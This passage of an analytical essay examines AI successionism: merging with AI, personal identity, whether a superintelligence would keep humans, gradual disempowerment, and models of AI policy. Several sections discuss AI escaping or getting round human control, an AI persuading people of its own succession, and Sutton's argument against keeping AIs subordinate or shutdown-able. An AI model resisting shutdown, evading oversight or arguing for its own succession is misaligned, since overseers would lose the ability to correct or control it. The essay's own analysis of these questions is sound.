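Engineers will improve the hardware, but the brain may be the slow part. In *The unbearable slowness of being*, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) compared people typing, playing video games, solving Rubik's cubes and memorising cards, and found that they all worked at about 10 bits per second. (The figure is lower than Coupé's because a listener who knows the context can predict much of what a speaker will say.) The senses take in about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second whatever device he connected to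 it, so a telephone would work just as well.

Their estimate covers what people can do deliberately, and an implant might pick up more than that, such as a half-formed picture that its owner couldn't describe. Musk could reasonably hope for a richer link than speech. But a richer link doesn't solve his problem. The time a person and an AI need to make a decision together is:

T = h + l + m

Here h is the time the person spends thinking, l is the time they take to communicate, and m is the time the AI needs for its part. Suppose the two run a factory. For each decision, the person thinks for 10 seconds and types for 5, and the AI takes a hundredth of a second. A perfect implant would cut l to zero and let the pair decide about 1.5 times as fast. If the person were removed, the AI would decide about 1,500 times as fast as the pair does without an implant.

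The pair could still do better than the AI alone if the ten seconds of human thought improved the decision enough. This was true in chess for some years around 2005, when teams of people and computers beat the best programs playing alone. The programs then got better, and a grandmaster who overrules one today usually picks a worse move. The merged minds Buterin hopes for and the augmented workers Verdon expects would face the same pressure in every field at once.

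People might also keep the human part because they want a human to decide, just as courts use judges even though flipping a coin would be quicker. But then the human stays because of a rule, and the implant does nothing to help enforce that rule against competitors who ignore it.

### Whether the merged mind would be us

Another way to keep up would be to speed up the brain itself by replacing its neurons with faster artificial ones. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon doing this one layer at a time. A gentler version would replace individual cells. At a thousand neurons per second, replacing all of the brain's roughly 86 billion would take about two years and nine months, and the patient could keep working throughout.

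The philosopher David Chalmers used a case like this in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) to argue that the patient would stay conscious. Suppose each artificial cell does exactly what the old one did, so the patient behaves as before. If experience depended on living tissue, it would have to fade or vanish as the cells were replaced. Halfway through, the patient might look at a bright red tomato and sincerely say it looked bright red, while having only a faint pink experience. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind. But people are wrong about their own minds fairly often, and supporters of some theories of consciousness accept this odd result. They think consciousness depends on physical structure, and that a chip running the same program might feel nothing.

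Even if the patient stays conscious, they may not be the same person. Torres argues that nobody can upload themselves, because a program, unlike a self, can be copied. If one copy were in France and another in China, you would be in two places at once, which makes no sense. Torres quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading a "very technologically sophisticated" form of suicide.

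Derek Parfit accepted most of this reasoning but concluded that identity isn't what matters in survival. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons divide someone's brain and put each half in a new body, and that both people wake up with the old memories and character. They can't both be the original, since they are two people and the original was one, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. So the original person no longer exists. But Parfit thought it would be absurd to consider this as bad as death, because the person would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully, and the success of the other transplant can't turn that into a failure.

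According to Parfit, what matters is a relation made up of psychological connectedness and psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. It comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit thought any reliable cause of this relation could be good enough, which would allow artificial neurons.

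The two parts can come apart during a long merger. As a simplification, suppose that an enhanced person keeps 90 per cent of these links each year, and call the connection strong while at least half remain. After t years the share left is:

0.9^t

About 53 per cent remain after six years, 48 per cent after seven, and 4 per cent after thirty. Continuity is preserved because each year is strongly connected to the next, but the person at the end is only weakly connected to the person at the beginning. Something similar happens to everyone between childhood and old age, and nobody calls it death. If an upgrade made the same change in an afternoon, it would destroy both connectedness and continuity, and by Parfit's standard the patient would lose nearly everything that matters in survival.

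Gradual replacement could preserve us if the artificial cells support experience and the change is slow. Merging with a superintelligence is different because it mostly adds to a mind rather than replacing its parts. Suppose all of someone's memories went into a mind a million times larger. The memories would still link that mind to the person, but they might have almost no influence on what it did. For that person to survive, their wishes and loyalties would have to keep guiding the whole mind, and a mind competing with others would be under pressure to abandon them.

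### Torres and the end of the species

A merger with AI would end *Homo sapiens* if everybody took part, even if it preserved every individual. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, thinks journalists have missed this. They have written about people who want separate AIs to displace humanity, while a larger group in Silicon Valley wants to become humanity's replacement. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and sees their quarrel as a disagreement within one camp over which replacement is best.

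Many in the larger group would say they want posthumans to live alongside ordinary humans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it "totally implausible". Once posthumans ran the world, ordinary people would contribute nothing to science, the economy or politics, but would still use land and energy that posthumans could use for something else. Torres sees no reason why beings so much more powerful would tolerate this for long.

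A transhumanist would reply that preserving the species was never the goal, and that if everyone alive chose to change and nobody died, there would be no victims. Mourning the species would then be like mourning childhood. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, described it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Transhumanists also defend "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's body. The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg argues that this includes the right not to alter it, so anyone who preferred to remain human could do so.

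The reply works against the charge of extinction, since most people object to extinction because it would kill them. It only partly answers the argument about coexistence. A right to stay as you are is worth something only if others respect it, and the people relying on it would be far weaker than the posthumans. But Torres assumes that the powerful keep only what is useful to them, whereas people look after elderly parents, old churches and the last thousand or so mountain gorillas. The first posthumans would also have human brothers and sisters, and looking after humans would take only a tiny fraction of their resources, as the calculation based on Shulman and Bostrom's division shows. The danger comes after many generations, or if posthumans compete so hard with one another that none of them can spare anything for humans.

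Torres's examples of pro-extinctionists are less convincing. One is Dario Amodei, who has written that uploading "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" and that it carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that the species should die out. Amodei's passage shows that he takes a posthuman future seriously, but not that he wants humans gone.

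In a later essay, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) claims that about 8.3 billion people, which is everyone, don't want posthumans to take over. That is an exaggeration, since many of the Americans whom Anthis and colleagues surveyed didn't support a ban on AI smarter than humans, though most did. But the transhumanist reply depends on everyone choosing freely, and a majority that doesn't want the technology built hasn't chosen it.

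### Musk and the biological bootloader

In August 2014 Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up, then hands over control. Ginevra Davis, the writer who spoke at Faggella's San Francisco meeting, recalls the tweet at the start of her essay in Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

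Musk sounded pleased with the idea on 5 October 2026, when he replied to a user who had brought up his 2014 language. He posted that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Among the reactions Torres collected, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying and wrote that the richest man in the world was "ready to replace humans with machines". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk's endgame was finally clear. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, took Musk to be claiming that people are building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder interpretation, presenting the post as a new version of his old warning and Musk as still worried about AI safety.

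Marcus and Miller read more into the sentence than it supports. It describes what success would be for a bootloader, and someone could say that without thinking humans are only bootloaders or should disappear once the job is done. A real bootloader also stays on the disk, because the computer needs it to restart. But Musk could easily have added that humans should survive, and he didn't. He had once hoped humans weren't just a bootloader, and now he described being one as a way for humanity to succeed.

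The change wasn't sudden. Earlier in 2026 Musk had already told Dwarkesh Patel that humans would become a tiny share of all intelligence, and that a future with intelligence in it, ideally including the human kind, would be "a good thing". He called himself very pro-human and said he wanted to make sure "humans are along for the ride". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these remarks in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz wouldn't call Musk a successionist "per se", because Musk would still prefer humans to survive, but he thinks Musk is "not all that torn up about it".

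Musk defends humanity more firmly in his later interviews. In a conversation that Tablet magazine released on 1 December, the interviewer asked him about the bootloader idea. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (December 2026), he answered that humans shouldn't bow out. He said that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, whereas humans have shown that they can cope with conditions on Earth, so they should remain as a last safeguard. He also retold the story of his quarrel with Larry Page, placing himself on the side of humans. Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), describes his reasoning as based on engineering, not sentiment.

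If digital intelligence ran for a thousand years without failing, it would no longer need humans as a backup, and Musk would have to say whether he wanted them for themselves. His loyalty to humans in the Page story suggests that he would. It is also unclear what humans could do as a last line of safety. According to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*, Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that people are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time. Without control of the system, humans couldn't stop it from doing harm and could at most start again after it broke down.

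Taken together, his 2026 statements show that he wants humans to survive, has given up on their staying in control, and still thinks the spread of intelligence and consciousness matters most. When The Economist asked if he would board a rocket with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of exploding, roughly the risk he has given for AI ending humanity, he said yes. He argued that he couldn't stop AI and might as well try to influence it. Unlike a rocket's passengers, though, most of the people exposed to the risk from AI haven't agreed to take it.

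### Kept because we are interesting

Musk mainly hopes that a superintelligence will find people interesting. He wants AI to seek the truth and be curious about the universe, and he thinks a curious AI would rather watch a civilisation spread to other planets than look at empty ones. He made this argument to Walter Isaacson in an interview released on 20 October, two weeks after the bootloader post. According to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), he had recorded the interview on 6 August, so he wasn't responding to the outcry. In 虎嗅网's translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (October 2026), he compares our future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, where people mark out the boundary and mostly leave the animals alone.

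Mowshowitz objects that being more interesting than a rock isn't enough. An AI that wanted interesting things could compare humans with everything else it might make from the same matter and energy, and it would be surprising if humans came first. Musk told Patel that robots would be duller than people because they are all alike, but an AI that cared about variety could build different ones. And if it did keep humans because they were interesting, it might make their lives as interesting as possible to watch, whether or not those lives were good to live.

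Curiosity also needs fewer people than there are. A pollster who asks a random sample of n people a yes-or-no question gets within this distance of the true share, 19 times out of 20:

1.96 × √(0.25 / n)

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a survey of a million has one of about 0.1 points. An AI that wanted to understand humanity would learn a great deal from the first million people but very little from the last million. It might want more people so it could see how whole societies develop, but it could also keep detailed recordings.

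The history of chimpanzees isn't reassuring either. At most a few hundred thousand remain in the wild, and the species is endangered, mainly because people clear its forests for other uses and hunt the animals for meat. Scientists curious about hepatitis kept others in laboratories and infected them with it, and learned something about the disease. The US National Institutes of Health wound down its chimpanzee research between 2013 and 2015, after an expert report found most of it scientifically unnecessary and animal-welfare campaigners pressed for an end to it. The campaigners cared about the chimpanzees, which is different from being curious about them.

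### Kept because AI would care

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, proposes building AI to care about people. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that trying to keep a superintelligence submissive won't work, because it will find ways around whatever people set up. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother, whose instincts and hormones make her respond to its crying. Hinton wants engineers to give AI something equivalent. He thinks a caring AI would choose to keep its instinct, as most mothers would if they could switch theirs off.

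That last claim is the best part of the argument. An AI that cared about people would resist any change that made it stop caring, for the same reason Gandhi would refuse Land's pill. So people might have to solve the problem only once, but they would have to do it before the system became too powerful to correct, and Hinton said he didn't know how. Maternal care evolved over hundreds of millions of years because animals that neglected their young left fewer descendants. An AI would have no comparable tie to us unless engineers deliberately created one, and they would need to be able to check that it was there. Mothers also sometimes fail their children, and human societies have relatives, neighbours and courts to step in when they do.

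Fei-Fei Li, another AI researcher, disagreed with Hinton at the same conference and said she wanted AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Humans under a superintelligent mother would be like babies, who get fed when they cry but don't decide where the family lives. Children accept this because they will grow up, but these humans would stay dependent forever. Their lives would resemble the pet's life that Buterin dismisses, although the AI would be more affectionate.

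In one of Musk's ideas about AI design, humans are the parents. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, his company's AI, "that's your daddy", and tell it to expand human consciousness. Mowshowitz called this "so profoundly unserious". In the Tablet interview, Musk recalled a more careful idea from a safety conference in Puerto Rico: AI should maximise the total freedom of action of all humanity, so long as people don't harm each other. This would avoid Li's objection, because people who have a lot of freedom aren't infants. But total freedom would be hard to measure, and it could rise while some people lost all of theirs, or just because there were more people, each with very little.

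### Kept because we have something to sell

Verdon and Andreessen both expect trade to give AI a reason to keep people around. Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage does guarantee that the weaker side will have something to sell, but in Andreessen's version wages can be very low. The principle is less favorable to people if trade is measured in energy, which both people and machines need.

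Suppose a person can write 10 songs or 2 reports in a day, and an AI can write 100 songs or 1,000 reports with one kilowatt-hour of electricity.

| | Songs | Reports | Reports given up for each song |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, one day | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| AI, one kilowatt-hour | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

The AI is far better at writing both songs and reports, but it gives up 10 reports for each song it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a report. So the person should write songs, and the AI should buy them. But the AI can make a song itself for 0.01 kilowatt-hours, so it will never offer more than that. If it offers 0.008, both sides gain, and the person earns 0.08 kilowatt-hours for a day's work of 10 songs. A person needs about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day, which is 2.3 kilowatt-hours. The wage would buy less than 4 per cent of that, even if electricity turned into food without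 any loss.

The person starves even though the trade benefits both sides. Some human work might still pay enough to live on, because buyers want a human to do it. People pay to hear a mediocre singer they know, and they might keep doing so as long as they had some other income.

A person with a farm would be fine in this example, because they could eat what they grew and sell songs on the side. So the argument from trade depends on what people own, and on the stronger side respecting that ownership. Ricardo was describing England and Portugal, which could each have defended their cloth and wine. If an AI could take the farm with fewer resources than it would need to buy what the farm produces, it would have no reason under comparative advantage to trade instead.

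### Losing control without a takeover

This could go wrong without any AI seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by observing that companies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they couldn't run without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people like them enough to repeat them. Voting and consumer choice help too, but Kulveit and colleagues think these work as well as they do because ordinary people can withhold something the powerful need.

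They then describe what happens as AI takes over these roles. A firm replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so firms make less for people and more for other firms. The government comes to collect most of its taxes from AI companies, so it has less reason to please its citizens, much as the rulers of some oil states can ignore a population whose labour they don't need. The companies use their wealth to influence the law, and AI writes most of what people read about it. Each change makes the others easier. All this can happen without hostile machines or anyone deciding that humans should lose their influence.

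People could also be getting richer while it happened. Suppose human incomes grow at 3 per cent a year, while the income of AI-run firms, initially a tenth as large, grows at 30 per cent. After 20 years, people earn 80 per cent more than they did, but their share of all income has fallen from 91 per cent to about 9. They might be content until they tried to buy land or to change a law that those firms depended on.

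A common objection is that aligned AI would prevent this. If everybody had a capable, loyal assistant, the assistants might notice the trend and help people stop it. Citizens could also vote for high taxes on AI firms while votes still counted, much as Norway set up strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them since. But noticing a trend doesn't always help. Governments have understood arms races and continued them anyway, because each was afraid to be the one that stopped. A poor person's assistant would also be up against a rich company's much larger systems, even if both were loyal to their owners.

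*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore weakens all three reasons for thinking that AI would keep us. Even an AI that cares about its owner might work for a firm, and the firm has to survive in a market that no longer depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues want ways to measure how much influence humans still have, so that societies can act before it is gone.

### Giving control away on purpose

Some of the people most worried about AI also expect humans to give up power in the end. "AI 2040", the follow-up to "AI 2027" by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, describes a future they would welcome, called Plan A. According to Torres's essay on the singularity and war, scientists in this plan take the time to solve alignment, and people then willingly give all power to AIs they have good reason to regard as virtuous. Torres, a hostile critic, thinks the plan's supporters haven't worked out how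 a human-run world would become AI-run without a fight.

Scott Alexander, who helped with Plan A, defended it in October 2026 in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. He wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". The writer Will Solfiac was shocked by how many AI safety advocates would rather have an AI utopia in which humans have no power than carry on as we are. Alexander's choice of words is odd next to Hinton's, because Hinton thinks our best chance with superintelligence is to be babies.

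A deliberate handover is still better than the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because people could examine the AIs first and refuse. They could also hand over control gradually and take it back if they didn't like the results, though taking it back would get harder every year that machines did the work. After two generations in which AI ran the hospitals and power stations, there might be nobody left who knew how to run them.

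## How far values explain the disagreements over policy

Verdon and Buterin disagree about how fast AI should develop. They also have different values, since Verdon can accept a future without humans and Buterin can't, but this may not explain why they want different policies. When they debated AI in March 2026 on a podcast run by the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm, the organisers thought they were really arguing about whether anyone can steer the technology at all.

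### The debate between Buterin and Verdon

a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lasts 98 minutes. Buterin and Verdon joined Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, and Shaw Walters, who founded a company called Eliza Labs. The organisers summed up e/acc as the view that progress is the only path forward, and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. They didn't mention extinction in either description.

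Both men fear that a small group will end up controlling AI. The programme lists surveillance and concentrated power among the biggest risks, and about 18 minutes of the debate cover open-source software, open hardware and AI that people run on their own machines. Their views overlap here, since Verdon wants a constitutional right to own computing power and Buterin wants everyone to have a personal AI that is loyal to its user.

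Verdon and Buterin disagree about how to keep power spread out. According to *Can Decentralized Tech Stop AI's Power Monopoly?*, a BitcoinEthereumNews article based on another outlet's report of their exchange, Verdon thinks that broad competition spreads power faster than rules can, and that stopping to build safeguards could let less scrupulous developers get ahead. Buterin wants people to build the safeguards deliberately. One of his tools is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. With such proofs, outsiders could check how an AI reached a decision while its owner kept the model secret.

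BitcoinEthereumNews raises two good objections to Buterin's tools. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford, and cryptography doesn't change that. Many blockchain systems also give people votes in proportion to the tokens they own, so a rich AI company could buy influence over the body meant to check it. But the cost of chips is just as much of a problem for Verdon, because faster competition may not spread power if only a few companies can afford to compete. The internet spread information widely for a while, but then a handful of platforms came to control much of it. Economists and engineers could make progress on this dispute without first settling whether humans should survive.

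Coinlive reported that Buterin doesn't oppose artificial general intelligence but thinks it would be safer in eight years than in four. He said a four-year delay would be worth it and a 400-year delay would not. He argued that more computing power can't speed up the kinds of progress that involve people and take account of their circumstances. He gave the example of American cities where some people build advanced technology while others are homeless, and called this "extremely imbalanced acceleration".

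Buterin also said he doubts that humanity can choose the eight-year path. This concedes much to Verdon, who thinks a pause would fail because China would secretly carry on. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit replies to people who think technology follows a fixed course. He grants that humanity isn't very coordinated at present, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate choice, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could decide which technologies to develop. The trend is debatable, since governments have cooperated on the ozone layer but failed to cooperate on many other issues. But if humanity can get better at coordinating, its current weakness is a reason to work on that ability.

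The published list of topics doesn't include whether humans ought to survive. The closest topic is how humans can stay relevant as machines grow more powerful, which rests on the assumption that humans will be around and will want to be relevant. The list is only a rough guide to what divides Buterin and Verdon, because the organisers chose the questions and Lazzarin isn't neutral about speed. He also recorded an episode for a16z called "The Case Against an AI Pause". Still, the list covers the next thousand years, and the two men had plenty to disagree about without settling whether humans should survive that long.

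### Comparing values with policies

If people's views about human survival determined which policies they favored, those who shared a view would mostly want the same speed. The table gives six people's positions and the belief that most strongly connects each person's values to their policy.

| | Could a future without humans be acceptable? | Should AI development slow down? | View of central control | Main belief behind the policy |
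|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | No | No | Opposes it | AI is a tool, so its owners will control it |
| Buterin | No, though humans may change their form | Yes | Distrusts it, but would accept a shared pause button | A superintelligence could escape control |
| Verdon | Yes | No | Opposes it | A civilisation that stops growing will die |
| Land | Yes | No | Thinks it can hold the process back | Competition favours more intelligence |
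| Sutton | Yes | No | Opposes it | Succession is inevitable |
| Faggella | Yes, if the successor is worthy | Yes | Wants governance of advanced AI | A race could produce an unworthy successor |

These six people make 15 possible pairs. In seven pairs, both people give the same basic answer about a future without humans, and three of those seven pairs agree about slowing down. In the other eight, the two people give different answers, and four of those pairs agree about slowing down. So in this group, sharing a view of succession barely predicts whether two people want the same speed. Six well-known people aren't a random sample, and a survey of AI engineers might find a stronger connection. But the table shows that neither view of human survival commits a person to one policy.

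Andreessen and Buterin are the clearest example of people with similar values and opposed policies. Both want a large human population to flourish and to stay in charge. According to 80,000 Hours, Andreessen and an account that campaigns about AI risk both shared Buterin's 2023 essay approvingly. The essay's pictures show three views of progress. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind them and utopia ahead. Buterin sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. Andreessen could share all of Buterin's values and still reject this picture, because he trusts markets to find a good path and Buterin doesn't.

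Sutton and Andreessen hold opposed values but favour the same policy. Both resist central control of AI, but Andreessen fears that officials and large companies will use it to rule everyone else, while Sutton also thinks it may be wrong to keep powerful AIs subordinate. They would probably disagree about a law that let companies build whatever they liked but barred AIs from ever owning property or refusing an order. Andreessen would have little reason to object, since he already describes AI as something that people own and control, but Sutton would see the law as close to legalising slavery.

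Distrust of authority explains the pattern in the table better than views on succession do. It came up in Buterin's conversation with 80,000 Hours as a hidden source of many disagreements about AI. Four of the six in the table distrust or oppose central control, and three of those four oppose slowing down. Buterin shares the distrust but still wants a way to pause the world's industrial AI hardware. As Bitcoinist reported, he thinks getting governments to agree on a way to do this would take the "hard work of actually trying to cooperate", and he prefers that to trusting a single great power. Distrust of authority also depends partly on factual beliefs about how often officials will abuse a power and what will happen if nobody has it.

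### A simple model of the choice

A calculation can show how values and beliefs combine. The numbers below are an illustration, and nobody has measured them. Going faster is worthwhile if:

G > Δp × L × (1 − s)

G is the gain from speed, such as earlier cures. Δp is how much speed raises the probability of losing humanity, and L is how bad that loss would be. The last term, s, is the share of the loss that a successor would make up for. It is 0 for someone who thinks nothing could compensate for the end of humanity and 1 for someone who thinks an AI civilisation would be just as good.

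Suppose L is 100 and G is 2, so that the gain from speed is worth 2 per cent of humanity's future. Dividing G by L × (1 − s) gives the highest added risk a person should accept:

| Share of the loss a successor makes good (s) | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.99 | No limit |

Someone with an s of 0 and someone with an s of 0.9 will both want to go faster if doing so adds 1 per cent to the risk, and both will want to slow down if it adds 30 per cent. Their values lead to different policies only when the added risk is between 2 and 20 per cent.

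Many people's estimates of the danger fall in that range, including Musk's 10 to 20 per cent. But these are estimates of the total risk, and Δp is only the part that depends on the decision. Suppose the total is 20 per cent, a slowdown would halve it if everyone complied, and there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone would comply. Then trying to slow down removes:

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01

That is one percentage point, too little to justify a slowdown even for someone with an s of 0. Figures like these would make sense of Musk's decision to build AI despite thinking it so dangerous. If a slowdown handed the lead to a more reckless developer, Δp could even be negative, and a person who cared only about humans would have a reason to hurry. This is why the question at the centre of the Buterin–Verdon debate matters. Someone who moves from thinking a slowdown has a one-in-ten chance of working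 to thinking it has an even chance should count five times as much risk against going faster.

The formula also shows why it is hard to infer people's values from the policies they support. One person may think that speed adds 1 per cent to the risk and that no successor could make up for the loss of humanity. Another may think that speed adds 10 per cent but that a successor would make up for nine tenths of the loss. Both expect the same loss overall, so they will vote the same way on a pause. They would differ only in how they reacted to new evidence of danger or answered a direct question about succession.

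### What a successor would have to be like

Successionists can't simply choose a high value for s. It depends on what they think is worth having, which is a question of values, and also on whether the AI that takes over would provide it, which is a question of fact. Someone who wants the universe to be full of happy minds needs the AI to be conscious, its experiences to be good, and its good qualities to last once it has power. If the first two conditions each have an even chance and the third has one chance in five, the probability of getting all three is:

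0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05

An AI with arbitrary goals would probably do worse than this, since most goals have nothing to do with anyone's happiness. But suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of meeting the standard and producing a future twice as good as humanity's, and that its future is otherwise worthless. Then s is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1, and the highest acceptable added risk rises only from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent. On these figures, a successionist who would gladly see the right machine replace humanity should be nearly as cautious as someone who wants humans to inherit everything.

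Successionists may even have a reason to be more cautious. If humanity survives, it can take its time and build the worthy successor later. A successionist who is confident that it will do so has 200 to lose instead of 100. The hasty AI is worth 10 on average, so s is 0.05, and the limit is:

2 / (200 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0105

That is about 1 per cent, half the risk that the person with an s of 0 would accept. Faggella's wish to slow down fits this calculation well.

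Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) accuses successionists of moving between two claims. The first, which is easier to defend, is that some kind of succession may happen one day and could even be desirable. The second, which they need in order to oppose precautions, is that the kinds of succession we will get if nobody prevents them are good. Kulveit also warns against treating an AI's persuasiveness as a sign of moral wisdom. Some people gave money and affection to versions of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model, and argued for its rights, though hardly anyone would want it to run the future. So an AI's persuasive case for its own succession shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of s by much.

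The e/acc founders avoided this conclusion in 2022 because they expected competition to favour conscious minds, so almost any winner would have a high s. Evidence that the most competitive AIs were not conscious would therefore weaken their case for speed.

### Whose lives count

The gain from speed depends on a person's other values as well as their view of succession. If AI could prevent every death, someone who counts only the 8 billion people now alive could accept up to 0.75 percentage points of added extinction risk for each year gained, or 3 points for four years. If they also count 800 billion people who might live later, the limit falls by a factor of about 100. Both calculations give a successor no value.

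People who cared only about their own survival would accept very different levels of risk from AI at different ages. An 85-year-old has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying in any year, and so about a 34 per cent chance of dying within four. If AI could save them, they could accept up to a 34 per cent risk of being killed by it in order to have it four years sooner. A healthy 20-year-old has about a 0.4 per cent chance of dying in the same period, so they should refuse even a 1 per cent risk. Both might still say that human survival matters. Few people are this selfish, but concern for an ageing parent or a sick child also gives people a reason to accept more risk to get AI sooner.

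Buterin's preference for a four-year delay over a 400-year one also makes sense in the model. If four years of speed are worth 2, a four-year delay loses 2 and a 400-year delay loses about 200. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent and four extra years of research would halve it. The short delay then gains 5, while the long one gains at most 10, by removing the risk completely. For someone with an s of 0.9, even the short delay gains only 0.5, which is less than the 2 it loses. People could therefore agree about every fact and still want different policies because they value a successor differently.

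Verdon's claim that we must grow or die puts the largest possible value on speed. If slowing down meant the death of civilisation, G would be about as large as L, and even someone who cared only about humans would accept almost any risk from AI. His policy therefore depends on treating a slowdown as the end of growth, not on his willingness to see humans replaced. That assumption is hard to believe of a four-year delay. Andreessen's warning about nuclear power is a more modest version of the same concern.

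### Choices that better evidence wouldn't settle

Values explain much more of the disagreement over what to build than of the disagreement over speed. If engineers could reliably make an AI do what its makers intended, and everyone accepted the proof, Δp would be close to zero, at least for accidents, and most of the camps' reasons for disagreeing about speed would disappear. But Andreessen would still want tools that people own, and Buterin would want to join AI minds to human ones. Faggella would want some AIs to be conscious and free to develop, and would eventually want one to take over. They would also disagree about whether people should always keep the power to shut such a system down, and no experiment could show which of them was right.

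Some of these choices will come up before anyone solves alignment. Legislators may have to decide whether AIs can own property, and companies already decide whether their models should accept being switched off. Such decisions depend directly on whether people believe humans are entitled to stay in charge. Sutton's objection to keeping AIs as slaves doesn't depend on a forecast about extinction, so evidence that control is safer wouldn't refute it.

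An unusual value can also matter a great deal if someone with access to a powerful model holds it. Hendrycks worries about engineers who might release a dangerous system for the sake of the happy AIs it could create. Even if views about succession explained almost none of the public argument over a pause, one such engineer could have more effect than thousands of people arguing about policy, and comparing the camps' public positions can't measure that risk.

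### Whether the work comes before the values

The model assumes that people start with values and beliefs and work out a policy from them. Kulveit suggests that some people instead start by working on AI, then come to accept ideas that make the work easier to live with.

Kulveit's argument begins with people at AI companies. Most of them know the basic case for worry, that minds far more powerful than ours might not stay under our control or share our values. They speed up the technology anyway, and like almost everyone they want to think of themselves as good. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Kulveit explains it with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Two of a person's beliefs can also lead to conflicting predictions, and the person feels better after adopting an idea that reconciles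 them.

Kulveit also lists other sources of tension. People are sad to think that machines will make human achievements irrelevant, and frightened that everyone might die. They want to be on the winning side of history, and after a few centuries of rising prosperity they think of progress as good. To relieve all this tension, an idea has to make AI's builders heroes, put them on the right side of history and promise a good future, and successionism does all three. Nobody has to design such an idea for the purpose, because people constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the ones that feel right.

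The old ideas are easy to find in successionist writing. Some make humanity seem less worth keeping, as when Faggella complained on Twitter about "dumb apes forever". Others are put in the language of campaigns against racism, so that loyalty to humans looks like prejudice. Moravec and Sutton call AIs our children, and many writers treat succession as destiny. Kulveit's list also includes a passage in which Andreessen, adapting a manifesto by the Italian Futurist Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, declared that "we are not victims, we are conquerors". That passage doesn't really belong there, because Andreessen was saying that people will always be the masters of technology, which is the opposite of succession.

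In the model, a person who wants to keep building AI with a clear conscience can relieve the tension by raising s, which means deciding that human extinction would be fine, or by lowering Δp, which means deciding that the risk is small. Lowering Δp is easier, because telling colleagues that the risk is small has few consequences, while telling them that extinction would be fine may get someone fired. Kulveit lists "the risk is not that high" among the popular justifications and calls successionism a less common one. If he is right about the pressure, it should affect beliefs about danger more often than values. Disagreements that look factual would then be harder to resolve with evidence than the model suggests.

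The history of the camps gives his explanation some support. Verdon wrote the founding text of e/acc in the weeks before he started a company that designs AI chips, and Larry Page was running Google when he defended digital life. But Land welcomed the end of humanity in the 1990s, when he was a philosopher and wasn't building AI. Faggella makes a living studying the AI market, yet he wants development to slow down. Kulveit could reasonably reply that he is explaining why the idea spreads, so it doesn't matter who thought of it first. In that case, a few biographies can't test his theory.

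### How to test the explanation

Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest among people socially close to advanced AI development, and that it will grow as advanced AI gets nearer. He gives quotations but no measurements. A survey could ask people inside and outside AI companies how much a successor would make up for the loss of humanity. Even if the AI workers gave much higher figures, this wouldn't show that their jobs had changed their minds, because people who like the idea of succession may be more likely to choose those jobs.

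A better study would ask the same people to estimate s before they join an AI company, after a few years there, and after they leave. If Kulveit is right, their estimates should rise after they join, and should rise most among those who think their work is dangerous, since people who think it is harmless have nothing to excuse. If the values came first, the estimates would already be high before they join. People who work closely with AI may instead learn something about it that makes them respect it more. In that case they should keep the view after they leave, but if they held it to excuse their job, it should fade.

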